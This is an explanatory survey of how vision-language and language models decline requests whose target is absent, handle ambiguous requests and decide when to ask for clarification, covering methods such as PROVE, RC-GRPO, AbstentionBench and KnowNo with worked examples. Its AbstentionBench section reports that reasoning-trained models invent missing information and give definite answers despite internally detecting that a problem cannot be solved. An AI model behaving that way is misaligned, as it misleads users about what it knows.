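| Middle of the red mug | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bare counter | 0 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edge of the mug | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Nothing to go on | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An ordinary score would be 0.5 for both of the last two patches. The second number distinguishes a patch the mug half covers from one the system has no evidence about.

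When a request has no referent, Nautiyal and colleagues train every patch towards no evidence at all. If they trained the patches towards strong evidence against, a patch of bare counter would look the same whether or not the requested red mug was there, because the counter around a real mug also has strong evidence against. At test time, the system finds the patch with the most total evidence and reports that the referent is absent if even that patch has little.

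The researchers trained PROVE on gRefCOCO, in which about 9% of the training examples had no target. They compared it with a control that used the same network and examples but gave each patch a single score, and with Grad-ECLIP, an existing method that reads a map from CLIP without further training. They set the cut-off on a separate validation set, aiming for at most 10% false rejections, and kept it fixed for the test.

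| Method | Absent referents rejected (people / objects) | False rejections (people / objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 57.0% / 51.8% | 28.9% / 14.7% |
| One score per patch | 64.3% / 67.1% | 13.6% / 25.1% |
| PROVE | 65.7% / 66.9% | 7.2% / 13.1% |

PROVE caught about as many absent referents as the control, with roughly half as many false rejections. Some of this difference comes from how well each cut-off carried over to new pictures. Given one random request with a referent and one without, PROVE rated the one without as more likely to lack a referent 85% of the time for people and 81% for objects, compared with 82% and 79% for the control. By this measure, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, PROVE's advantage is modest.

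The two numbers per patch don't indicate absence without the right training. When Nautiyal and colleagues removed the part of the loss that pulls patches towards no evidence, the same measure fell to 0.56 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

PROVE's way of representing absence could make it hard to tell a counter with no red mug from a kitchen too dark to see. A clear view of the counter without the mug is good evidence that it isn't there, but PROVE learns to treat that view as a lack of evidence, and it would probably treat a dark view the same way. Nautiyal and colleagues' tests don't separate these cases. A robot may need to, because only in the dark kitchen should it try to get a better look.

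When a request is ambiguous, several objects can score high, because each patch has its own estimate. In one of the paper's examples, the map for "three zebras standing on the savannah" covers all three. If someone asked for "the red mug" and there were three, the map would show three regions but not that the person wanted only one. The robot would have to count the regions and compare the number with the request.

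### How many answers to withhold

A system that abstains when its confidence is low makes fewer mistakes but answers fewer requests. Researchers study this trade-off under the name *selective prediction*. *Coverage* is the share of requests that the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the confidence cut-off changes.

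Suppose a robot answers ten requests with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.71, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40. The answers at 0.84, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 are wrong.

| Answer only if confidence is at least | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 14% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% | 2 |

Raising the cut-off to 0.70 removes three mistakes without losing any right answers. Removing the last mistake also loses two right answers, which may be worthwhile if the request is for medicine but probably isn't if it is for a mug. Chow's rule from 1970 sets the cut-off based on the penalty for a mistake, which gives one point on this curve. The rule requires accurate probabilities, but the curve depends only on their order, so if the robot halved every confidence value, cut-offs half as high would give the same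 curve.

PROVE can rank its answers in this way, using the average vacuity of the patches it assigns to the referent. On gRefCOCO's pictures of people, its answers overlapped with the correct regions by about 62% on average when it answered every request, and by about 75% when Nautiyal and colleagues withheld the least certain half. The ranking is therefore useful, but 13 percentage points is a small gain for withholding half the answers.

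A risk-coverage curve counts all mistakes together. The wrong answer at 0.62 might be an orange mug, returned when there was no red one, and the one at 0.55 might be the wrong mug out of three red ones. Withholding both answers lowers the risk, but the curve doesn't show whether the robot should say "there is none" or ask "which one?"

### Returning a set of candidates

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s onwards, returns a set of candidates instead of one. The user chooses a coverage rate, such as 80%, and the method picks a cut-off so that the set contains the right candidate at least that often. Coverage here means the share of requests for which the set includes the right candidate, whereas in selective prediction it means the share of requests that the system answers.

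To calibrate the robot, someone collects nine requests for which the right object is known and records the score that the robot gave that object each time. In descending order, the scores are

0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30

For n requests and a target rate of 1 − ε, the cut-off is the kth highest score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.55, and the robot returns every object that scores at least 0.55.

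The formula works because the score of a new request's right object can be ranked with the nine old scores. If the new request is of the same kind as the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it is at least as high as the eighth highest old score, so the set includes the right object with a probability of 80%.

With the scores from the first table in this section, the robot returns one object for the counter with one red mug, all three for the counter with three, and none for the empty counter. When it returns several objects, it can use that as a cue to ask a question.

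The robot also returns nothing for the dark kitchen, where the best score is 0.50. A target of 90% gives k = 9 and lowers the cut-off to 0.30, so the robot returns all three dim shapes in the dark kitchen and still returns nothing from the empty counter. A target of 95% gives k = 10, but there are only nine scores, so the robot would have to return every object every time. Avoiding this at 95% takes at least 19 calibration requests.

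The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Poor scores lead to large or unhelpful sets, but the coverage rate still holds. It does, however, depend on several conditions:

- The new requests have to come from the same source as the calibration requests. A cut-off based on tidy counters in daylight has no guarantee in a cluttered kitchen at night.
- The rate is an average over many requests and over possible calibration samples. Sets for easy requests might include the right object 95% of the time and those for hard ones only 50%. With nine calibration requests, the true rate for a particular cut-off can also differ noticeably from 80%.
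- Every calibration request had a right object among the candidates. The 80% therefore doesn't apply to requests for something that isn't there.

Because of the last condition, an empty set doesn't prove that the referent is absent. It may be one of the misses that an 80% target allows. A designer could instead add "none" to the candidates, with its own score, such as 1 minus the presence score, and include absent-referent requests in the calibration. The set might then be "the orange mug, or none", which is more useful to the robot than an empty set.

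The kind of score matters for ambiguous requests. If the robot used softmax probabilities, three equally good red mugs would each get about 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.55, the set would be empty. The guarantee would still hold on average, but the robot could no longer tell from an empty set whether there was no red mug or several.

### Checking the request before looking for the target

A system can also ask a model whether a request is possible before trying to locate anything. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer screens. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the screenshot and the instruction and answers "yes" or "no". Gemini narrows down the area only after a "yes", and another model, UI-TARS-72B, then chooses the exact point to click.

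Kwak and colleagues tested this step on OSWorld-G, which has 54 infeasible and 510 feasible instructions. They compared three prompts. The basic one asks only for the answer, the second also asks for reasoning, and the third adds rules, including one to answer "yes" if there is even slight evidence that the instruction can be carried out. They also tried enlarging the screenshot. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

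| Prompt | Infeasible instructions rejected | False rejections | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68.5% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 72.2% | 9.9% | 44% |
| Reasoning and rules | 68.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Reasoning, screenshot enlarged 2× | 78.0% | 5.3% | 61% |
| Reasoning, screenshot enlarged 3× | 74.1% | 6.9% | 53% |

In the original OSWorld-G tests, where the same response had to either locate the target or reject the request, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 38.9% of the infeasible instructions. Kwak and colleagues credit the improvement to making the model think before it decides. But the basic prompt, which doesn't include a reasoning step, caught as many infeasible instructions as the prompt they chose, which included reasoning and rules. Asking about feasibility separately probably accounts for most of the gain, although the two studies may also have differed in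 other ways. The rules seem to have helped mainly by reducing false rejections.

The difference between 68.5% and 72.2% is only two of the 54 infeasible instructions. The false rejection rates are more reliable because they come from 510 feasible instructions.

Even a low false rejection rate can produce many wrong refusals when most requests are feasible. In this test, nearly one instruction in ten was infeasible, and 69% of the chosen prompt's rejections were correct. If only one in a hundred were infeasible, and the prompt rejected feasible and infeasible instructions at the same rates as before, about 17% of its rejections would be correct. A designer needs to estimate how often people ask for something that isn't there before deciding whether the check should end the task or only prompt another look.

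The check doesn't deal with ambiguity. Kwak and colleagues suggest that it could eventually ask the user to clarify, but for now a separate step rewrites vague instructions. For example, GPT-4o might turn "Share this" into an instruction to click the blue "Share" button at the top right. Rewriting raised accuracy on OSWorld-G by 9.6 percentage points, so the context on the screen is often enough to work out what the user meant. When it isn't, the rewriting step makes the forced choice, and the model that clicks receives an instruction that no longer looks ambiguous.

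Rewriting a request can make its target seem absent. The clicking model may recognise a floppy-disk icon when told to "Save the document". But if the rewritten request specifies a button labelled "Save", the model may search for that word, fail to find it and report an error.

*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) puts the check after the first attempt instead. Its model draws a box, and the software marks the box's centre and returns a close-up of that part of the screen. The model can then move the box, confirm it, or report that the instruction is "not applicable". After training, the 8-billion-parameter version rejected 57.4% of OSWorld-G's infeasible instructions and located the target for 74.7% of the feasible ones. The failures on feasible instructions include both misplaced clicks and false rejections, and the figures don't separate the two.

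A model given this procedure may not use it well. In one of the paper's examples, the original Qwen3-VL-8B put its first box on the button next to the correct one, received the close-up and confirmed the box without writing any reasoning.

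## Can models be trained to say "none" without refusing too much?

Developers can also train the model itself to decline by giving it examples in which the right answer is "none". This can raise rejection rates quickly, in one experiment from 30% to 95%. It is harder to keep the model from rejecting requests it could have answered, and to make it reject correctly on pictures unlike the ones it trained on.

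### Five mixtures of requests

Li and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected nothing on GroundingME because its training had included too few requests without a target. To test this, they *fine-tuned* the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They altered 30,000 RefCOCOg descriptions so that they fit nothing in the picture. From the originals and the altered versions, they drew five training sets of 30,000 examples each, with ratios of absent to present targets ranging from 1:8 to 2:1.

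The table shows how often each version located targets that were present and rejected requests for targets that were absent. The GroundingME accuracies for present targets are calculated from the published scores for each type of request.

| Absent to present targets in training | RefCOCOg: located | RefCOCOg: rejected | GroundingME: located | GroundingME: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.2% | 30.5% | 38.8% | 0% |
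| 1:8 | 90.4% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 3.5% |
| 1:4 | 89.9% | 87.9% | at most 33.0% | 8.0% |
| 1:2 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 33.0% | 11.4% |
| 1:1 | 86.8% | 94.8% | 31.5% | 16.4% |
| 2:1 | 83.1% | 97.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

The RefCOCOg results support Li and colleagues' suspicion. Training on about 3,300 examples of absent targets, the number in the 1:8 set, was enough to raise the model's rejection rate from 30.5% to 83.5%, and it also made the model slightly better at locating targets. With equal numbers of absent and present examples, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on present targets and rose by 64 points on absent ones.

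GroundingME's pictures and descriptions are much harder, and the training helped far less there. The version trained on the 2:1 mixture rejected 27.9% of the requests for absent targets, the highest rate, but located only 25.5% of the present ones. The version trained on the 1:2 mixture located 33.0% of the present targets but rejected only 11.4% of the requests for absent ones. Every fine-tuned version scored lower overall on GroundingME than the original model.

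Learning to refuse probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The 1:8 version rejected almost nothing on GroundingME, yet it located 6 percentage points fewer of the present targets than the original model. Training on RefCOCOg's short descriptions and smaller pictures may also have made the model worse at long descriptions of small objects. A version trained only on present targets would have tested this, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

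The further drop with the 2:1 mixture looks more like excessive refusal. Accuracy fell from the original model's 61% to 40% on objects that differ in small details, and from 36% to 17% on tiny or partly hidden ones, but it barely changed on descriptions that depend on position or counting. A model that has learned to look for wrong details might well reject an object whose details it can't make out. The scores can't confirm this because they don't distinguish false rejections from misplaced boxes. The 2:1 set also had only half as many examples of present targets as the 1:2 set.

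### How often a target is missing

The best mixture depends on how often people ask for something that isn't there. If a share p of requests has no target, and a model locates a share A of the present targets and rejects a share R of the requests for absent ones, it handles this share of all requests correctly:

(1 − p) × A + p × R

On RefCOCOg, the 1:8 version is 3.6 points better than the 1:1 version when the target is present and 11.3 points worse when it is absent. The two are equally good when

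p = 3.6 / (3.6 + 11.3) ≈ 24%

If one request in ten lacks a target, the 1:8 version gets 89.7% right and the 1:1 version gets 87.6%. If half of them lack one, the 1:1 version does better, with 90.8% right compared with 87.0%.

The same comparison between all five versions gives the best choice for each range.

| Requests without a target, in use | Best mixture on RefCOCOg | Examples without a target, in training |
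|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 1:8 | 11% |
| 10–29% | 1:4 | 20% |
| 29–34% | 1:2 | 33% |
| 34–60% | 1:1 | 50% |
| Above 60% | 2:1 | 67% |

The best training set has roughly the same share of absent targets as the requests the model will receive. This makes sense if fine-tuning teaches the model how often to expect "none" as well as how to recognise a mismatch. Li and colleagues' average gives equal weight to present and absent targets, which favours the 1:1 mixture. That mixture would be a poor choice for a robot whose owner nearly always asks for something that is on the counter.

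On GroundingME, the original model is correct more often than any fine-tuned version unless at least 31% of requests lack a target. All these figures weight a false rejection and a wrong box equally.

### Rewarding a justified refusal

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches the model to imitate given answers, and it may favour "none" because that answer is easier to imitate. The refusal is always the same short sentence. To imitate a box, the model must reproduce four particular numbers, and training penalises a slightly different box even if it would pass the overlap test. Yang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which scores the answers the model produces itself. Their method, RC-GRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

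In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same request, here eight. Each response i receives a reward r_i, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage of response i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards in the first stage of RC-GRPO are as follows.

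| | Box with an overlap of at least 0.5 | Any other box | "There are none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Target absent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the target is absent and all eight responses are boxes, every reward is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, so the software forces one of the eight to be a refusal. The refusal then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the seven boxes has about −0.4. The software also multiplies the advantages for absent targets by 0.5, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse faster than it learns to locate targets.

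The reward of −1 for a false rejection makes refusing worthwhile only when the model is fairly sure the target is absent. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the target being present, and its best box would be right 70% of the time when it is. Giving a box earns 0.7p on average, and refusing earns (1 − p) − p, so refusing is better only if p is below 0.37. If a false rejection earned 0 instead of −1, refusing would be better at any p below 0.59.

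The training set had only 2,000 examples from FineCops-Ref, half of them without a target. The dataset's makers created those by changing something in a request that had a target, such as "in front of" to "behind". In a second stage, Yang and colleagues used the record of these changes to reward good explanations. A correct refusal earned 0.2, plus 0.5 if the explanation mentioned the wrong detail in the request and 0.3 if it mentioned what the picture showed.

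They compared the result with other ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same examples. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to each request. Another was ordinary fine-tuning with an explicit penalty for false refusals.

| Training | Present targets located | Absent targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% |
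| Fine-tuning with a penalty for false refusals | 69.8% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| RC-GRPO, both stages | 69.6% | 61.1% |

A model trained with RC-GRPO rejected more than half of the requests for absent targets and lost only 4 points on requests for present ones. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse most of the time, even when the target was present. Yang and colleagues consider ordinary fine-tuning inherently unsuitable for grounding. That seems too strong, since Li and colleagues used it on RefCOCOg with very little loss, though they had a newer model, easier descriptions and 15 times as many examples.

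Yang and colleagues also claim that a higher overall score shows a strictly better model, but that score comes from a test in which a quarter of requests lack a target. By the formula above, RC-GRPO is the best of the methods they compared when between about 7% and 39% of requests lack a target. Below that range the original model handles more requests correctly, and above it DPO does.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows which parts produce the balance. Without the forced refusals, the first-stage model still located 68.0% of present targets and rejected 58.4% of absent ones, compared with 69.0% and 59.5% for the complete first stage. The forced refusals therefore mattered little, although Yang and colleagues call them essential. Without the 0.5 multiplier, the figures were 60.9% and 74.5%, nearly identical to DPO's. The multiplier thus mainly controls how readily the model refuses,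 and some of RC-GRPO's apparent advantage over DPO comes from refusing less readily. RC-GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning with a penalty is clearer, because it rejects far more absent targets at almost the same accuracy on present ones.

RC-GRPO also carried over better to other data than ordinary fine-tuning did. On gRefCOCO, which wasn't in the training set, it rejected 62–72% of the requests without a target, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning rejected 12.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, already rejected 58% on FineCops-Ref, and RC-GRPO raised that to 71%. Its accuracy when the target was present, calculated from the published scores, rose from about 65% to 67%. Yang and colleagues didn't test either model on GroundingME, where a description can contain one wrong detail among forty correct words.

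Rewarding Qwen2.5-VL-7B for its explanations raised its rejection rate by less than 2 points on FineCops-Ref and by about 4 to 5 points on gRefCOCO. Human raters also judged these explanations more faithful to the picture than the fine-tuned model's (3.7 against 2.9 out of 5). A good explanation makes a false rejection easier to correct. If a robot says "there is a mug, but it's orange", the person can reply that the orange one will do.

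### A token for rejection

*PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, and adds a token for rejection. Before answering, the model writes a location token, and a separate network turns the model's internal state at that token into an outline and a box. If the thing in the question isn't in the picture, the model should write the rejection token instead, and the software then returns an empty outline and box.

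A dedicated loss trains this choice. If y is 1 when the target is absent and 0 when it is present, and p is the model's probability of rejecting, the loss for one example is

L = −[ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

If the target is absent and the model gives rejection a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If the probability is 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The second half of the formula penalises false rejections in the same way, so the loss is symmetrical, unlike RC-GRPO's rewards.

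Wu and colleagues tested the token on HaloQuest, a set of questions meant to provoke hallucinations. A false-premise question, for example, might ask for the breed of the dog in a picture that has no dog. According to human graders, the version that could draw outlines and boxes but not reject handled 9.9% of false-premise questions correctly. Adding the token raised this to 33.2%. On questions whose pictures don't contain enough information, the score rose from 9.9% to 31.4%.

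The paper doesn't report how often the system rejects objects that are present. The system's score on questions about objects that are present but hard to see also rose, from 33.9% to 38.3%, which would be surprising if it had started to refuse indiscriminately. On RefCOCOg, where every target exists, the smaller version's boxes were right 83.3% of the time, so it can have falsely rejected at most about 17% of those requests. But without a score for the same system without the token, we can't tell how much the token lowered accuracy, if at all.

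The experiment also doesn't show that a special token works better than the word "none", since a model needs examples of absent targets to learn either. The token could still be useful in practice because it appears at a fixed point in the answer. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, but a designer could read the token's probability at that point and set a cut-off for each application, which would take much less work than training a new model whenever the share of absent targets changes.

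### Training a model to ask

Learning to say "none" doesn't help a model when a request has several matches, such as a request for "the red mug" when there are three. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* describes a way to train models to ask for clarification using ClearVQA, a dataset of clear questions that GPT-4 made vague. Because the researchers had the original questions, they knew what the imaginary user meant and could use GPT-4 to play that user.

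LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate examples of clarifying questions, mixed with direct answers to clear questions. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO). For an ambiguous question, the preferred response was to ask for clarification and the rejected one was to answer at once. For a clear question, the preferred response was to answer and the rejected one was an unnecessary "Are you referring to…?" Without the clear questions, this stage would not discourage the model from asking when it should answer.

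On a mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the 13-billion-parameter version asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous ones, and 94% of its requests for clarification were justified. GPT-4o, without this training, asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous ones, and 71% of its requests were justified.

As with rejection, the 94% depends on the mix of ambiguous and clear questions in the test. If the test had equal numbers of each, the trained model must have asked for clarification on about 3.5% of the clear ones. If only 4% of questions were ambiguous, roughly the share that Chen, Tseng and colleagues found in existing datasets, about three in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. The 54% may understate the model's performance. An annotator for the AmbiSteer study relabelled ClearVQA's supposedly ambiguous questions and found that only about half were clearly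 ambiguous, so in some cases the model may have been right not to ask.

The trained model answered ambiguous questions better when it could first ask the user a clarifying question, with an answer score of 37.9 out of 100, compared with 31.6 when it answered directly. Replacing the conversation with a written description of the picture gave a score of 33.3, so most of the gain came from what the user said.

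The simulated user could reply only "yes" or "no", and the model could ask at most three questions before it had to answer. This is enough for three mugs ("Do you mean the one on the left?") but not always for nine buses, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight possibilities. Real people would often say "the big one", so the experiment may underestimate how much a single question can achieve. It may also overestimate the benefit of asking, because real people, unlike GPT-4, can get impatient with questions.

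ClearVQA trains a model to either answer or ask. Jang and Kim designed AQuA to teach models to respond according to four levels of ambiguity. At the first two levels, the model should answer directly, because the target is obvious or the context makes it clear. At the third, a few things fit the request, and the model should list them. At the fourth, too many fit to list, and the model should ask which one the user means. If a user asked about "the red mug" in a photo, a model trained this way would answer directly if there were one, point out both if there were two, and ask for more detail if there were forty.

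The people who checked these levels for Jang and Kim agreed almost perfectly when a direct answer was appropriate. They disagreed more about whether the model should respond with a list or a question, and about whether one object was prominent enough to be the obvious target. Even a model that learned the labels perfectly would therefore sometimes respond in a way that some people wouldn't have chosen, although giving a list when someone expected a question does little harm.

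### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training language models to write out long reasoning before they answer made them worse at noticing missing information, though it might be expected to help. Many recent models have had this training, often with rewards for correct answers in maths and similar subjects.

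The researchers combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. For some maths and science problems, they deleted the background information and left only the final question. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

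Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary versions they came from. On questions where models should abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, even in maths and science. Letting them reason longer made their answers to ordinary problems more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. They often invented the missing information or expressed doubt while reasoning, yet still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to state this in their answers.

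Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim, but Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that used reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. This is stronger evidence because the copies from before and after that stage differ in little besides that training.

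The first experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with six pairs of models, although the paper might seem to contradict it. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, although they typically noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. People in a small comparison study spent about the same amount of time on both kinds of question.

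The researchers then trained four reasoning models with a reward for stopping once they had noticed the gap:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when it should, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. Suppose a model first mentions in the fifth sentence that the dog's weight is missing, and abstains after the twentieth. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after the sixth sentence instead, its reward is about 0.92. The reward for a wrong response is at most 0.5.

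About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. After training, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and their reasoning became 44% shorter.

A control experiment suggests that the efficient reasoning in the paper's title wasn't essential to the improvement in abstention. When the model was rewarded only for correct responses, with abstaining counted as correct on unanswerable questions, abstention still improved significantly and accuracy fell by only 2 points. Reasoning about unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. A simple length penalty made the reasoning much shorter but lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding early stopping therefore saves computation, but the improvement in abstention seems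 to come largely from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for declining them.

The two studies therefore barely conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues measured what happens when developers reward correct answers to answerable questions, while Tsvilodub and colleagues changed both the questions and the reward. In grounding, too, models trained only on requests that have a target rarely say "none", but they quickly learn to when training includes requests without one. The newer results are limited because the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt always warned that information might be missing.

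That warning may matter a great deal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ordinary maths training and tested it on AbstentionBench with and without an instruction to abstain when appropriate. After training, the model abstained on fewer unanswerable questions with the instruction (49.9%, down from 59.5%) but on more without it (45.2%, up from 38.7%). The instruction therefore had less effect after training. Unlike the starting models in Kirichenko and colleagues' main comparison, this one had only been through pretraining, so the maths training may have taught it some of the caution that an ordinary assistant already has.

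## When should a system ask instead of guessing?

A system should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the trouble of asking. For the robot looking at three red mugs, that depends on how sure it is which mug the person means, how much harm the wrong mug would do, and how much the person minds being interrupted. People seem to weigh all of these. In recent tests, phone agents rarely asked, even when they lacked a detail only the user could supply.

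### The ask-or-guess calculation

Suppose the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. As on a test that deducts points for wrong answers, a guess that is right with probability p is then worth on average

guess = p − (1 − p) × c

Suppose also that asking costs 0.1, for the interruption. The person may answer unclearly or the robot may misunderstand, so the action after asking is right 95% of the time:

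ask = 0.95 − 0.05 × c − 0.1

Declining is worth 0. The table compares the options for a mild, a serious and a very serious mistake.

| Cost of a mistake, c | Guess, 99% sure | Guess, 90% sure | Guess, 33% sure | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.40 | −3.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.79 | −1.10 | −13.00 | −0.15 | 0 |

At 90% confidence, guessing is better if the penalty for a mistake is 0.2, asking is better if it is 5, and the two are equal if it is 1. When the robot can't tell which of three mugs the person wants, asking is far better than guessing, even if bringing the wrong mug hardly matters. But if any of the three will do, any mug is a correct guess (p = 1), so the robot should bring one without asking.

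In the last row, a robot that is 90% sure should decline, because even after asking, it would make a very serious mistake one time in twenty. This might be the case when the robot is asked for a medicine bottle, which the person should probably fetch themselves.

A robot that can ask should guess much less often than one that can only abstain. With a penalty of 0.2, guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 17%, but beats asking only when p is above about 87%.

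If the request is for information, the system can also list an answer for every candidate. Suppose someone asks for the colour of "the bus", and the penalty is 0.03 for each extra bus the listener is told about and 0.2 for a mistake. Listing is better than asking when there are up to six buses (0.85 against 0.84 with six), and asking is better from seven onwards.

The choice of question matters too. With three mugs, "Do you mean the one on the left?" raises the robot's chance of being right from one third to two thirds at best, because a "no" leaves two mugs. "Left, middle or right?" can identify the right mug in one turn. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule in which the agent estimates how good its decision would be after each possible answer to a question, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts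 if no result is above zero.

### When the user can correct a mistake

The table's values assume that mistakes can't be corrected. That is true of an email sent to the wrong person, but someone who gets the wrong mug can say which one they meant. Suppose bringing the wrong mug still subtracts 0.2, but the robot then brings the right one. Guessing is now worth 1 − 0.2 × (1 − p), and asking is worth 0.89. The robot should guess whenever it is more than 45% sure, so it would still ask about three equally likely mugs but would guess between two.

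*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking a question with acting at once. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and the corrections that might follow if it acted immediately, and chooses the option with the higher expected net value.

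In one test, REVOIR and several other methods answered ambiguous questions, first with no chance of correction and then with a simulated user who corrected wrong answers. Once corrections were possible, only REVOIR needed less help in total than before, counting both clarifying questions and corrections. The other methods asked more clarifying questions than before, even though each one was now less useful.

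The calculation also assumes that the tenth question carries the same penalty as the first. If people tire of questions and that penalty rises above 0.3, a robot that is 90% sure should guess even when the penalty for a mistake is 5. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once, so a question about one task uses attention the others may need. The agent can then search for the missing detail itself, or ask and do other work while it waits.

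Like Chow's rule for abstaining, all of this depends on the robot's confidence being accurate, and a designer can't make up for poor estimates by choosing better penalties.

### How people decide

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make a similar trade-off. They gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. Participants knew either that the customer almost certainly preferred one kind or that the customer was equally likely to prefer either. They could list all the drinks, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

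Uncertainty about the customer made people more likely to list everything when the menu was short and more likely to ask when it was long. This matches the bus calculation, where the better choice changes from listing to asking as the list grows.

The other experiment used instructions, such as a friend in a small kitchen saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" when there are one, two or three closed cabinets. Another 118 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open a particular cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or do something else. Across all scenarios, the rating for asking was about 20 points higher with two possible actions than with one, but it did not rise further with three. It was also about 4 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

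Ratings for acting at once fell by about 26 points when a second option was added and by another 8 with a third. Part of that drop may come from the method. Participants rated each cabinet separately, so someone just as willing to open a cabinet without asking would have had to divide that willingness among three.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the results with *expected regret*, the amount a person loses on average by acting now instead of with full information. With the values used above, it is (1 − p) × (1 + c). At 90% confidence, that is 0.12 for a mild mistake and 0.60 for a serious one. Both are more than the 0.1 lost by asking a question, so asking would be worthwhile in either case if the answer always settled the matter. The robot in the table guesses in the mild case only because it might still get things wrong after asking.

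These experiments show when people say they would ask. Nobody had to answer the questions, so the experiments don't show how many questions a person would tolerate from a robot.

### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential rule for when a robot should ask. Its system, KnowNo, gives a language model the instruction and a description of what the robot sees. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its letter, and keeps those that pass a conformal cut-off calibrated on example tasks. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

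With KnowNo, a designer can set how often the robot should succeed, say 85% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the usual conditions for conformal sets are met and the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks and report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

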